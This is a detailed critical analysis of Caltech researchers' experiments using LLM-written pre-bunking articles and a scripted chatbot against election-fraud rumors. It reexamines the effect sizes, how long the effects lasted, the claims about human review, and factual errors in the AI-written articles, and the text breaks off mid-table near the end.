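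Finally, participants read the rumor article within minutes of the pre-bunk, but voters who see a pre-bunk in September may not encounter the rumor until November. The recontact survey measured only whether a belief formed in one sitting had lasted, because participants did not read another rumor article before answering. Testing whether the protection lasts would have required holding the rumor article back until the second survey.

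## What did the articles change, and for how long?

The pre-bunks stopped belief in the rumors from rising and reduced the fall in confidence in the national election. When researchers surveyed participants again, one to two weeks later for most, about 30% of the effect on rumor belief remained and the effect on election confidence had disappeared. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) report the detailed figures in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, a preprint they revised in June 2025.

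### Belief in the rumors right after reading

The main result follows from four averages on the 0-to-10 scale of rumor confidence.

| Group | Before reading | After reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo, then rumor article | 4.89 | 5.32 | +0.43 |
| Pre-bunk, then rumor article | 4.85 | 4.78 | −0.07 |

The two changes differ by about half a point. The regression gives a treatment effect of −0.551 with a standard error of 0.066. A standard error shows how much an estimate would typically vary by chance if researchers repeated the experiment with new participants. A range of about two standard errors on either side puts the difference between 0.42 and 0.68 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

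Most of the half-point difference comes from the placebo group, whose belief rose after reading Breitbart. Belief barely changed among people who read a pre-bunk first. The pre-bunks therefore worked mainly by preventing persuasion, and did little to reduce the belief in fraud that many participants already held.

However, the survey didn't measure belief in the rumor between the pre-bunk and the rumor article. The pre-bunk may have lowered belief by half a point before the Breitbart article pushed it back up. The final score would be the same if the pre-bunk had changed nothing at first and then blocked the article's effect.

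The share of people who believed the rumor, meaning they rated it above 5, rose from 44.2% to 48.8% in the placebo group. In the pre-bunk group it fell from 44.6% to 43.3%, so more than four in ten still believed the rumor right after reading an article that refuted it. The share of believers afterwards was 5.5 percentage points lower in the pre-bunk group than in the placebo group, a difference of about one person in 18.

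Counting believers misses some changes in belief, because a person who goes from 10 to 8 is still a believer. Linegar and colleagues report that some firm believers became less sure of the rumor and some doubters became a little more sure it was false. They also report greater belief in facts about elections.

### How large is half a point?

In the text of their preprint, Linegar and colleagues describe the placebo group's rise from 4.89 to 5.32 as "around 5 SD". SD normally stands for standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers typically lie from the average. A change of five standard deviations would be one of the largest effects ever seen in a study of political opinion.

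This is almost certainly a labeling mistake. The reported "SD" for these averages is 0.09, and 0.43 divided by 0.09 is about 5. But individual answers can't have a standard deviation of 0.09 when the average Republican starts above 7 and the average Democrat below 3. The 0.09 looks like the standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. With about 2,100 people in each group, that implies a standard deviation of around 4 points, or somewhat less after allowing for the survey weights. A change of five standard deviations would then be well over 10 points, which is impossible on this scale.

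The figures for election confidence have the same problem. The text describes a drop of 0.37 points as "around 4 SD", but the supplement lists the variance of that measure (the square of the standard deviation) as about 9. The standard deviation is therefore about 3 points, and the drop is roughly an eighth of that.

Cohen's d is a better guide. It divides the difference between two groups by a standard deviation so that readers can compare studies with different scales. Linegar and colleagues report a d of −0.23 for rumor confidence. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

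Even this figure depends on which standard deviation is used. A half-point change and a d of 0.23 imply a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, much less than the spread of 3.5 to 4 points between participants. The team probably used the standard deviation of the changes in people's answers, which is smaller because most people give similar answers a few minutes apart. Dividing by the spread between participants would give a d of about 0.14. Both calculations are legitimate, but the second better shows how small the pre-bunk's effect was compared with the differences between voters.

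Before reading anything, Republicans rated their assigned rumor about 4.6 points higher than Democrats did. The immediate effect of a pre-bunk was about an eighth the size of that gap.

Small effects are normal for messages this short. In the EU video study, Biddlestone and colleagues found effect sizes (d) of about 0.08 to 0.38. The comparison is loose because their videos covered manipulation techniques rather than particular claims. Still, the AI-written articles seem to fall within the usual range for pre-bunking, which is a decent result for a few minutes of reading.

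### Confidence in the national election

National election confidence fell from 6.62 to 6.25 among participants who read the placebo and from 6.69 to 6.52 among those who read a pre-bunk. The regression estimates that the pre-bunk left confidence 0.189 points higher than the placebo did (standard error 0.046, 95% confidence interval about 0.10 to 0.28). This effect is statistically significant but only about a third as large as the effect on rumor belief.

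The pre-bunks prevented about half of the fall in confidence, if the placebo group shows what the rumor articles would have done without them. The share of people who rated their confidence above 5 fell from 68.4% to 63.9% with the placebo and from 69.0% to 66.2% with a pre-bunk.

The result is weaker for participants' own ballots and those in their county. Before weighting, average confidence that officials would count a participant's own ballot fell by 0.52 points with the placebo and by 0.49 with a pre-bunk, so the pre-bunks barely reduced the drop. For ballots in the participant's county, the estimated effect was 0.089 with a standard error of 0.047, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

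Linegar and colleagues focus on the national question because confidence is lower there and fraud at that level matters more to policy makers. But turnout is most closely tied to people's confidence in their own ballot. That confidence also fell, which is a bit surprising because the rumor articles were about a handful of states where most participants don't vote. If the pre-bunks can't prevent that fall, they may improve people's opinion of elections elsewhere more than their willingness to vote.

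### One to two weeks later

Among the 3,520 people who took the second survey, the effect on rumor confidence had shrunk to −0.167 points (standard error 0.071), or 30% of the original effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 0.03 points to one of about 0.31, so some effect probably lasted, but it could be close to zero. The evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker than the evidence for the immediate one.

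The gap closed because the rise in rumor confidence caused by the Breitbart articles almost disappeared in the placebo group, without anyone correcting it. Among those in the group who returned, average confidence was 4.82 at the start and 4.87 at recontact. By then 43.4% of the placebo group believed their rumor, slightly fewer than at the start, compared with 42.3% of the pre-bunk group. The difference between the groups' shares of believers had fallen from one person in 18 to about one in 90.

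This recovery makes the pre-bunks look less useful, because their main immediate benefit was to protect people from a rise in belief that would mostly have gone away by itself. The protection didn't necessarily wear off, since there was much less of that rise left to protect people from.

The remaining effect looks more like a small correction. The pre-bunk group fell from 4.80 at the start to 4.70, and this drop accounts for about two-thirds of the remaining gap. Some people may have learned a fact from the pre-bunk and remembered it, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

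Temporary protection can still be valuable if it comes at the right time. A voter who reads a rumor the weekend before an election doesn't have two weeks to recover before deciding whether to vote or what to share. The placebo group read only one article in the experiment, whereas people who see the same rumor every day might not return to their earlier view. In that case, a pre-bunk could have a larger lasting benefit than this experiment found. Testing this would have required showing people the rumor repeatedly.

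The effect on national election confidence was 0.015 points at recontact (standard error 0.054), which is indistinguishable from zero. The team had predicted in its preregistration that effects would shrink but last for a week, which was true for rumor belief but not for election confidence.

Linegar and colleagues suggest that facts are enough to counter a specific claim but not a deeper skepticism about elections. That may be true, but a simpler explanation for why the placebo and pre-bunk groups ended up about equal is that confidence had recovered in both. The share of people with confidence above 5 had returned to 69.3% in the placebo group and 69.5% in the pre-bunk group, both slightly higher than before the experiment. Deep skepticism might still explain why a pre-bunk can't raise confidence above its usual level.

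Caltech wrote in its announcement that the system "mitigated a decrease in election confidence" and that "this effect was still measurable a week later". This is misleading because it suggests that the benefit for election confidence lasted, which the June 2025 results contradict. The effect on rumor belief did last, and it is the only lasting effect mentioned in the journal abstract on WashU's site. The team's second experiment had the same pattern, according to the chatbot paper by Linegar and colleagues, although an election took place between its two surveys.

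### Results by party and the test for backlash

The table gives the share of believers in each party.

| Party | Group | Before | Right after | Recontact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Placebo | 75.8% | 81.6% | 75.6% |
| Republicans | Pre-bunk | 75.7% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Independents | Placebo | 39.7% | 44.3% | 40.0% |
| Independents | Pre-bunk | 42.7% | 40.4% | 37.6% |
| Democrats | Placebo | 20.6% | 24.2% | 18.8% |
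| Democrats | Pre-bunk | 20.7% | 20.8% | 19.7% |

Republicans seem to have benefited most at first. The share of believers was almost the same in the two Republican groups before reading, and right afterward it was 8 percentage points lower in the group that had read a pre-bunk. For Democrats, the difference was about 3 points.

On average, however, the Breitbart articles affected Democrats most, even though Breitbart writes for conservatives. In the placebo group, rumor confidence rose by 0.70 points among Democrats, 0.33 among independents and 0.25 among Republicans. Many Democrats presumably moved from, say, 1 to 3, which doesn't make them believers, while many Republicans were already near the top of the scale and had little room to rise. Among Democrats who read a pre-bunk, the average rose by only 0.15 points.

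Linegar and colleagues found no significant difference between the parties, so the table does not establish that pre-bunks work better on Republicans. The immediate effects on confidence in national elections were also similar, at about 0.17 points for Democrats, 0.18 for independents and 0.22 for Republicans.

At recontact, the differences in the share of believers had mostly disappeared among Republicans and Democrats. Independents who had read a pre-bunk kept the largest drop, from 42.7% to 37.6%. This could easily be chance, because each group had only a little over 500 independents by then, though it would make sense for people without a party to be easier to persuade for good.

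The team also looked for backlash, in which a correction makes people believe the false claim more strongly. This was a particular concern with Republicans, who were the most likely to believe the rumors already and might have resented an article telling them they were wrong. Backlash would have shown up as higher confidence in the rumors, or lower confidence in elections, among people who read a pre-bunk than among those who read the placebo.

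Linegar and colleagues found no sign of backfire in any party right after reading, which fits recent doubts about how often corrections backfire. The Republican figures are reassuring even without the placebo comparison, because the share of believers fell by about 2 points among Republicans who read both a pre-bunk and a Breitbart article.

The estimate for independents' election confidence at recontact is about 0.11 points lower with a pre-bunk, which is the closest any result comes to a warning sign. The difference between independents and Democrats on this measure is not statistically significant, and comparing several groups and outcomes will usually produce one or two unfavorable estimates by chance.

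A test of averages can't rule out backlash in individuals, though. If a few people became angry and believed the rumor more, the average could still fall because a larger number believed it less. A breakdown by how strongly people believed the rumors at the start would be more informative than one by party, since a quarter of Republicans weren't believers and a fifth of Democrats were. The team preregistered a similar analysis but left it out to save space.

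### The strongest and weakest results by rumor

The effects varied a lot between rumors. The last two columns of the table show the unweighted change in national election confidence, in points.

| Rumor | Believers, placebo | Believers, pre-bunk | Confidence, placebo | Confidence, pre-bunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter rolls | 42.1% → 52.2% | 44.2% → 45.4% | −0.49 | −0.16 |
| Hacking | 40.6% → 46.6% | 45.4% → 40.0% | −0.37 | −0.26 |
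| Voter fraud | 47.8% → 52.0% | 43.9% → 42.9% | −0.32 | −0.03 |
| Voting machines | 43.7% → 45.1% | 45.2% → 41.5% | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| Blue shift | 46.9% → 48.0% | 44.3% → 46.1% | −0.20 | −0.25 |

The voter-rolls article was the most persuasive of the five. In the placebo group, average confidence in the rumor rose from 4.78 to 5.79. Even among Democrats, the share who believed it rose from 19.6% to 31.0%. In the pre-bunk group, average confidence rose only from 4.68 to 4.73. The pre-bunk reduced the increase by almost a full point, about twice its average effect across all five rumors.

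Some of the articles' effect may have lasted. At recontact, 39.6% of the pre-bunk group believed the voter-rolls rumor, compared with 43.7% of the placebo group. The pre-bunk group had started at 44.2%. People may remember the placeholder birth date because it explains a strange number and takes only one sentence to repeat, but the experiment didn't test this.

The article promoting the blue shift rumor had almost no persuasive effect for prebunking to prevent. In the placebo group, average confidence in the rumor fell slightly after people read it, from 5.21 to 5.07. The share of believers still rose by a percentage point, because a few people crossed the midpoint while others moved down elsewhere on the scale. The article may have been weak. It is an interview with a legal analyst, Hans von Spakovsky, who repeatedly qualifies his suspicions with "if" and says "I don't have evidence of misconduct".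 The voter-rolls article, by contrast, is full of exact counts.

Linegar and colleagues conclude that the pre-bunk failed on "exactly the rumor that did not need to be inoculated against". They are right that it failed, but they understate the need to counter the rumor. Nearly half of the participants assigned to this rumor already believed that late changes in the count were a sign of cheating, and that share didn't fall after they read an explanation of why such changes happen. An election official would probably want those people to change their minds, whether or not one Breitbart interview persuaded anybody new.

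The result for the blue shift rumor also contradicts the team's statement that, for each rumor, the articles convinced people who hadn't read a pre-bunk. The results for the other four rumors are more consistent with that statement, although the rise for the voting machine rumor was small.

The ranking of the five rumors is uncertain because the groups are small and the differences in effect between them are not statistically significant. The share of believers changed most for the hacking rumor, but its pre-bunk group happened to start about 5 points higher than its placebo group, and some of the drop may just be people returning to a more typical answer. The voter-fraud article, the only one refined with human reviewers, did about as well as the others on average.

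The pattern still makes sense for a method that mainly prevents persuasion, since it can only show a large benefit when a rumor is persuasive. An election office with limited time would do best to pre-bunk the rumors that are gaining new believers. A rumor's popularity is a poor guide to which ones those are, because a widely believed rumor can gain few new believers.

### Would booster messages help?

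The obvious response to fading is to repeat the pre-bunk with a "booster", a later message that renews the protection of the first, as a booster shot does for a vaccine. Linegar and colleagues suggest that confidence in elections in particular may need regular boosters. They cite Maertens and colleagues, who found that boosters aimed at memory made resistance to misinformation last longer. Biddlestone and colleagues also call for research on repeated pre-bunking.

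Readers would presumably tire of a booster that repeated the same article by the third time, but an LLM can write a new version of the pre-bunk for almost nothing. Even so, someone who was willing to read one article about voter rolls may not want to read another a week later.

Whether boosters would work depends on why the effect faded. If people forgot the facts in the pre-bunk, a reminder should help. At recontact, the team recorded whether participants recalled the article, so it could check whether the effect lasted longer among those who did. The result would only be a hint, since people with good memories may differ in other ways, but the team could start there without collecting new data.

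Forgetting can't fully explain why the gap shrank, because much of it closed when the placebo group recovered. Election confidence was already back to normal by the second week. A booster sent to everyone then might have raised it further, but there is little reason to expect that, because neither group had risen much above its starting level at any point in the experiment.

A booster would be more useful just before people encounter the rumor again. For an election office, this probably means sending one in the last days of voting and another during the count, rather than weekly from September. A good test would give some participants a booster at the start of the second survey and then show everyone a new article endorsing the same rumor. The booster would be unnecessary if the first pre-bunk still protected people at that point; otherwise, the test would show how much protection a second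 article can restore.

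## Does the tool need a human editor?

The case for using the tool at scale depends on whether its articles need human editing. "Purely AI-written pre-bunks were just as effective as those receiving human feedback," Linegar told Caltech. The wording of the journal abstract on WashU's site is a bit more careful: articles written with human feedback were "no more effective" than those without it, so the human effort per rumor "can be substantially reduced".

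The experiment supports a weaker claim. Linegar and colleagues found no clear sign that the unreviewed articles were worse, but they could easily have missed a fairly large difference. "Effective" also means only that an article changed what people believed. Such an article can still contain false statements, and the most serious ones are in the one article that experts reviewed.

### What counted as human-assisted

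Only the voter-fraud article counted as human-assisted. In their conference slides, Linegar and colleagues show a "Human In The Loop" group of 403 people who read a pre-bunk and 431 who read the placebo, the same numbers assigned to the voter-fraud rumor. The other 3,459 participants, who were assigned the other four rumors, make up the "Only AI" group.

The label is a little misleading, because the reviewers' comments changed only the prompt and Claude still wrote the final text. Even the four AI-only articles had some human help, since the task description included an instruction to imitate the "final edited version" of an example.

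The bigger problem is that the two groups read about different rumors. In the regression tables that Linegar and colleagues published with the June 2025 paper, rumor confidence among people who read the placebo ended up 0.24 points higher for the four AI-only rumors than for voter fraud (standard error 0.10), after accounting for starting beliefs and other characteristics. The Breitbart articles on those four rumors were probably more persuasive on average, so the AI-only pre-bunks had more persuasion to prevent, an advantage unrelated to the lack of human review.

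The voter-rolls rumor had the largest advantage. Its placebo group ended up 0.78 points higher than the voter-fraud rumor's, a gap bigger than the average effect of a pre-bunk. This makes it hard to interpret the June 2025 abstract's statement that some AI-only messages achieved "larger protective effects", since the most successful of them also targeted the most persuasive rumor.

### How large a difference could the study have missed?

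The table compares the estimated effects of the reviewed article with those of the four AI-only articles, in points on the 0-to-10 scales. A pre-bunk should lower rumor confidence and raise election confidence. The two separate effects on rumor confidence at recontact are approximate because they are calculated from the overall average.

| Outcome | Reviewed article | AI-only articles | Difference | 95% confidence interval for the difference |
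|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumor confidence, right after | −0.48 | −0.57 | −0.10 | −0.38 to +0.19 |
| Rumor confidence, recontact | about −0.27 | about −0.14 | +0.12 | −0.20 to +0.45 |
| National election confidence, right after | +0.31 | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.37 to +0.07 |
| National election confidence, recontact | +0.10 | −0.01 | −0.11 | −0.37 to +0.15 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, since every interval includes zero. This is what Linegar and colleagues mean by finding no evidence that human feedback helped. The AI-only articles did better on rumor confidence right after reading, but the reviewed article did better on the other three measures and raised election confidence about twice as much right after reading. These results are only weak evidence for review, and they aren't evidence that it makes no difference, because the same people answered all the questions and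 the differences could be due to chance.

A study can fail to find a difference because there isn't one or because it has too few participants. The first difference in the table has a standard error of 0.146 points, so the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.41 points, or about three-quarters of the average pre-bunk's effect. If skipping the review had reduced the effect by a third, the team would probably have reported the same result.

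Showing that two methods are equally good takes a different kind of test. Researchers decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Suppose election officials would accept a loss of 0.1 points, about a fifth of the average effect, to skip the review. The AI-only articles wouldn't pass, because the first interval in the table includes losses of up to 0.19 points. They would just pass with a limit of 0.2 points, which is about 40% of the reviewed article's effect.

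The result for election confidence is even less precise. The interval includes a loss of 0.37 points, more than the reviewed article's entire estimated gain. The AI-only articles did raise confidence compared with the placebo, but the data can't show how much of the possible benefit they delivered.

Linegar and colleagues acknowledge that the sample for each rumor is small, but they never set a limit on the loss of effectiveness they would accept. It would have been fair to say that they found no clear difference, but "just as effective" goes too far.

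### A trial that would answer the question

A better trial would randomly assign participants to read either the LLM's draft of a pre-bunk for a rumor or an expert's edited copy of that draft. Both groups would then read the same article about the rumor, so any difference between the groups beyond chance would come from the editing.

The trial would need many rumors. The 2024 experiment had only one reviewed article, and surveying a million people about it would show precisely how well that article worked, but not whether review usually helps. Twenty rumors with two versions each would be much more informative, even with fewer readers per article.

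A trial would need a manageable number of participants. Judging by the precision of the 2024 experiment, about 14,000 people would give it an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than 0.1 points, assuming that review really makes no difference. With a limit of 0.2 points, about 3,500 would be enough, fewer than the team surveyed in 2024. Both figures are a bit low because they ignore the variation between articles.

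The researchers should also record how long each edit takes. Even a small improvement might justify 20 minutes of an expert's time, but spending two days on each article would bring back the bottleneck the tool is meant to remove.

### Are the articles accurate?

The team promised in the README it gave the model that "all factual information provided in prebunks is carefully verified". The survey couldn't test this, because readers who don't notice a wrong number may find it as convincing as a correct one.

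The voter-fraud article has the most facts to check. Apart from the misplaced decimal point, its figures for the Maricopa County recount match those Bradner and Rappard reported for CNN.

The Cyber Ninjas recount is a poor source. Three election experts who went through the company's records concluded that it had failed to count the ballots accurately and that its figures for Biden's gain and Trump's loss had no basis, according to a report excerpted on Election Law Blog. It is fair to mention that even a partisan review didn't find a Trump victory. But the model presented the count as confirmation of the result, where a careful editor would have cited the official tally.

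The article's next claim is worse. The model wrote that the Arizona Secretary of State's office had investigated and found "only one confirmed case" of a vote in a dead person's name, out of 3,420,565 ballots cast statewide. This seems to garble a different office's finding. *Arizona official refutes review that counted 282 dead voters* (Associated Press, 2022) reported that Attorney General Mark Brnovich's investigators checked 282 names of supposedly dead voters from the Cyber Ninjas review. They confirmed one case, and that person's ballot had not been counted.

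The model named the wrong office and reported one case among 282 suspicious names as one among all the ballots in the state. The claim that there was only one case is also false. Brnovich's office had filed three other criminal cases over dead voters, none connected with the Cyber Ninjas list. In one, a Scottsdale woman pleaded guilty to mailing in her dead mother's 2020 ballot, and a judge sentenced her to probation in April 2022, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office (2022). The office also announced the sentence of a Cochise County woman who had done the same thing.

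The model's broader point still holds after these corrections. KTAR's *Brnovich says some claims of dead voters in 2020 election* (2022) quotes a letter in which Brnovich called the cases his office had prosecuted "isolated instances". Even four such ballots would be about one in 855,000. But someone who wants to discredit the article only has to produce a conviction. Naming the wrong office may also have made the article less persuasive. Skeptical Republicans would probably have found Brnovich, a Republican who was seeking Trump's endorsement at the time, more credible than Arizona's secretary of state, who was a Democrat.

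The article also leaves an allegation unanswered. Its weakened dose includes the claim that there were 74,243 mail ballots "with no clear record of them being sent". The model's text calls the claims false, then turns to the recount and the question of dead voters without explaining where the number came from. A suspicious reader is more likely to look up that number than anything else in the article.

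The four unreviewed articles have fewer errors of this kind, mainly because they contain fewer facts. The only real statistics in their refutations are in the voting-machines article, where the model wrote that Georgia's hand recount of 5 million ballots confirmed the result with "a tiny 0.1053% difference". It didn't explain what differed. That percentage of 5 million is a little over 5,000 votes, and Biden won Georgia by fewer than 12,000. A difference that size would be unremarkable in the total number of ballots counted but alarming in the gap between the candidates.

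The model's article on hacking contains no statistics that could be wrong, but it includes some bad advice. It lists "mismatches with exit polls and pre-election surveys" among the traces that large-scale manipulation would leave. Ordinary polling errors produce the same mismatches. Polls underestimated Trump's support in both 2016 and 2020, so a reader who applied this test could conclude that someone had hacked both elections.

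Even the placebo article contains doubtful facts. The model cited a study of 50 cities by "Dr. Michael Lofton", a project by "Carlos Mendes" and a remark by a transportation expert called "Aisha Patel". It gave no employer, publication or date for any of them, and it mentioned Mendes's project as if readers already knew about it. The model may have taken the names from material that the team did not publish, but they look invented. This matters little for the experiment, since claims about office vacancies are unlikely to change anyone's opinion of elections, but it suggests that the model can easily invent experts when an article seems to need them.

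The reviewed article has the worst factual problems, which complicates the case both for and against human editors. The review didn't make the article accurate, and the reviewers were presumably judging whether the false claim was weak enough and the refutation clear enough. Spotting a misattributed investigation takes someone who knows Arizona elections or looks the claim up.

### Do people respond differently to AI and human writing?

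The 2024 experiment had no human-written pre-bunk, and neither did Linegar and colleagues' second experiment, which compared AI-written articles with AI chatbot conversations.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* provides the closest evidence, from two experiments with 1,223 people in total. A misleading article written by AI influenced participants' reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to AI. This suggests an "AI-written" label wouldn't necessarily make a pre-bunk ineffective, although people may be less forgiving of an election office than of an anonymous article. The study varied only the byline, so it can't show whether an expert would have written something more persuasive.

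In the same study, the article persuaded people even though it was misleading. Warning them beforehand about AI-generated information lowered their general trust in such information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. If an election office skips fact-checking, readers are therefore unlikely to do it themselves.

Some indirect evidence suggests that human writers wouldn't make the effects last longer. Linegar and colleagues cite work by Carey and colleagues (2024) suggesting that human-written fact checks don't raise confidence in election administration for long either. The gain in confidence from AI-written pre-bunks also faded, so its short duration probably has more to do with the difficulty of the task than with whether a human or an AI wrote the text.

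### What front-loaded expertise can and cannot catch

The team responds to the worry about missing editors by saying that the human work happens earlier. Linegar told Caltech that the method lets the team "front-load human effort and expertise". Experts refine the prompt once, officials supply verified facts, and every later article benefits from both.

This should work well for problems that recur in every article, such as a weakened dose that is too convincing, and for common questions that a good fact sheet already answers.

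A stricter prompt could also have prevented several of the factual errors. The guidelines didn't forbid the model from using figures that weren't in the supplied facts. One extra sentence forbidding this might have kept out the Arizona investigation and the Georgia percentage. The articles would become more general, though, because CISA's page had little information about particular states. An election office could make up for this by adding its own audit results and court cases to the fact sheet.

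Even a strict instruction wouldn't catch everything, because an LLM may fail to follow it, as the model did with the dose's length limit. The model can also copy a number correctly but attach it to the wrong total. The fact sheet may be out of date, for example if a court has convicted someone since officials wrote it. Front-loading also creates the risk that a mistake in the template or fact sheet will spread to every article made from them, whereas a human writer's mistake usually affects just one.

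Newer models may solve part of this, but the Arizona error came from a lack of good sources, and any model that relies on its memory for local facts could repeat it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) and similar audits examine how chatbots answer election questions, which is a different task from writing an article from supplied facts. To measure accuracy on the tool's task, researchers would have to generate perhaps a hundred pre-bunks from a fixed fact sheet and count the statements that the sheet doesn't support.

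Until someone does that, an election office should have a person check each article before publishing it. Checking is much less work than writing. The refutation in the voter-fraud article has about half a dozen figures, and someone with access to the state's records could trace them in an afternoon at most. Software could help by listing every name and number that isn't in the fact sheet. The list would help less with the unanswered claim about 74,243 ballots, because the checker has to notice that an explanation is missing.

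## Does a chatbot work better than an article?

In the Caltech team's second experiment, the chatbot reduced belief in election rumors, but its estimated effect was about half that of an article with the same facts. It may have increased confidence in the national election more than the article did. Neither difference between the two is statistically significant. The team had expected the chatbot to do better because, unlike an article, it can answer a voter's own questions.

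### The second experiment

Linegar and colleagues surveyed 5,432 registered voters from YouGov's panel between 24 October and 4 November 2024, the day before the presidential election. Of these, 4,385 (81%) took a follow-up survey between 11 and 15 November, after Donald Trump had won. A person's two surveys could be 7 to 22 days apart.

As in August, participants received a pre-bunk or placebo before the rumor articles. This time, the survey software assigned 4,808 people to a chatbot and 624 to an article. GPT-4o wrote the text for both. The placebo was about making a plan to vote and about laws that bar people with felony convictions from voting.

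Each participant read two rumor articles on one of two topics, voter fraud or voter rolls. The voter-fraud articles described lawsuits alleging that enough non-citizens had registered in Arizona and Nevada to swing close races. One voter-rolls article was about dead, duplicate and impossibly old registrants in New Mexico, and the other was about voters over 150 years old in a state's database. Linegar and colleagues say that all the rumor articles were real and published, but they describe the last one as citing "hypothetical reports". That article closely resembles the story Claude invented for the August pre-bunk on voter rolls.

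### How the chatbot works

The chatbot follows a script, which keeps conversations similar enough to compare. Three parts, which the team calls agents, handle each message in turn:

1. The classifier works out what kind of message the user has sent: an answer to the last question, a new question, a disagreement or something off topic. It also looks for frustration and for "jailbreaks", which are attempts to take control of the chatbot and make it produce false or harmful text.
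2. The tracker records what the user has said and which question in the script is active. It then determines whether the chatbot should ask a follow-up, repeat the question or move on.
3. The writer produces the reply. It works from the conversation so far, the tracker's instruction, the pre-bunking article and the CISA facts.

Suppose a user replies to the explanation of placeholder birth dates with "My neighbor died last year and still gets election mail." The classifier would label this a follow-up on the same topic, and the tracker would keep the script where it is. The writer could then use the CISA facts to explain that officials need time to remove dead voters from the rolls. An article can address the comment only if its author anticipated it.

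The scripted chatbot first offers a refresher on claims of election fraud. It then presents an article about each of the two rumors and asks for a reaction. At the end, it asks whether the user's views of the claims have changed. Users can skip questions.

The chatbot gives users much of the article's content, so the experiment mostly tests what a conversation adds. The chatbot can also draw on GPT-4o's general knowledge, so two users may not get exactly the same facts. Nobody can check a reply before the user reads it.

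### What changed overall

The main results combine both formats, but nearly nine in ten participants had the chatbot. The table gives the treatment effects, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Outcome | Right after | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the assigned rumor | −0.320 (0.054) | −0.200 (0.079) |
| Confidence in rumors on the other topic | −0.480 (0.088) | −0.436 (0.139) |
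| National election confidence | +0.163 (0.039) | +0.077 (0.070) |

Average rumor confidence started at about 4.7 in both groups. After the rumor articles, it rose by 0.19 points in the placebo group and fell by 0.13 in the pre-bunk group. The immediate effect was smaller than the half point in August, but the lasting effect was about the same (0.20 points, compared with 0.17). A larger share of the effect lasted mainly because the immediate effect was smaller.

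The immediate effect on rumor confidence was almost identical for Democrats, independents and Republicans, at about 0.3 points each. After the election, the effect was largest among independents (−0.350), who had also kept the largest drop in August. The pattern is a bit less likely to be chance because it appeared in two experiments, but the gap between independents and party supporters is still not statistically significant.

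The gain in national election confidence looks more fragile. As in August, people's confidence in their own and their county's ballots didn't change significantly. Linegar and colleagues reran the analysis on the 37% of participants who passed both attention checks. The effect on national confidence shrank to 0.046 points (standard error 0.061), while the effect on rumor confidence stayed at −0.316. The team hadn't preregistered this reanalysis, and the smaller sample makes it less precise, but a real effect of reading the material should not be weakest among the people who paid the most attention.

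About a third of the 8,093 people randomly assigned to a group also dropped out before the end of the first survey. Completion rates were similar with the pre-bunk (66%) and the placebo (68%), and including the available answers from people who dropped out made little difference to the rumor results.

### Why did belief in other rumors fall even more?

Someone who learned about voter rolls also became less likely to believe rumors about non-citizen voting, and vice versa. Linegar and colleagues read this as broader resistance to election misinformation. If they are right, election officials could protect voters against several rumors with one message. But it is strange that a pre-bunk works better against rumors it doesn't mention than against the one it does.

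The scale probably explains this. Linegar and colleagues describe the measure as a rating from 0 to 10, but their regression tables don't fit that description. In the simplest model, the average later score in the placebo group is about 1.21 plus 0.893 times the average starting score. The group's average also rose by about 0.17 points. Writing *x* for the average starting score gives:

*x* + 0.17 = 1.21 + 0.893*x*, so *x* ≈ 9.7

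On a 0-to-10 scale, a starting score of 9.7 would mean that nearly everyone agreed completely with the rumors. The same calculation for the assigned rumor gives a figure close to the published average of 4.7. The 9.7 makes sense if the measure adds two ratings, giving a scale from 0 to 20.

The effect per rumor would then be about −0.24 right after reading and −0.22 after the election. That is smaller than the direct effect at first and about equal to it later. The paper doesn't describe the measure as a sum, so this is an inference, but it would explain the puzzle without assuming any unusual psychology.

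The effect on other rumors is large, even at half the size. This may be partly because participants read two articles promoting rumors on their assigned topic and none on the other, so nothing pushed their belief in the other rumors back up. The two topics also overlap. An ineligible person on the voter rolls is a potential illegal voter, so facts about how officials check eligibility count against both kinds of rumor. The experiment didn't test whether the same pre-bunks would help against a more distant rumor, such as hacked voting machines.

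### Did the election hide a lasting effect?

The pre-bunks' effect on national election confidence was no longer distinguishable from zero after the election. Linegar and colleagues point to the winner effect. Republicans' confidence was 0.18 points lower than that of otherwise similar Democrats right after the rumor articles, but 0.82 points higher after Trump's victory. That one-point swing is about six times the pre-bunks' immediate effect.

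This didn't bias the comparison, because random assignment gave the pre-bunk and placebo groups similar shares of Republicans. But it could have hidden a lasting benefit. If Trump's victory convinced two Republicans who had doubted the count in October that it was honest, they would give the same answers in November, even if a pre-bunk had earlier made one of them less doubtful. The large changes in confidence also made the estimate less precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.21, which includes both no effect and the full original gain.

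However, the August effect on election confidence also disappeared within about two weeks, with no election in between. The gain would probably have faded anyway, though the winner effect may have sped this up.

If a pre-bunk protects confidence against disappointment, it should have helped Democrats most in November, because their side lost. The estimated effect on them was 0.094 points with a standard error of 0.123, which is too imprecise to show whether it helped. A better test would recontact some participants just before the election and others just after it.

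### Leaving the rumor articles uncorrected

Linegar and colleagues did not send participants a general correction after they read the rumor articles. People in the pre-bunk group had at least seen a refutation, but the roughly 2,760 people in the placebo group had not, and some of them read the articles the day before they could vote.

Caltech's ethics board approved the study. The team argues that participants were never told the claims were true, and that repeating false claims can sometimes reinforce them. They also saw little sign in November that belief had risen. The regression tables support this, since average rumor confidence in the placebo group was about 0.3 points lower after the election than before the experiment.

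That result is reassuring, but it only became available after people had voted. The worry about repeating the claims is also a bit awkward in a paper about pre-bunking, which repeats false claims to refute them. A better reason not to correct the articles immediately was that doing so would have ruined the follow-up comparison. A short correction at the end of the second survey would have avoided that problem.

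### The chatbot and the article compared

The team preregistered the prediction that the chatbot would have a stronger effect than the article. They also predicted that the chatbot's effects would last at least a week, but weren't sure the article's would. The table compares the two formats, after adjusting for participants' starting scores.

| Outcome | Article | Chatbot | Difference (standard error) |
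|---|---|---|---|
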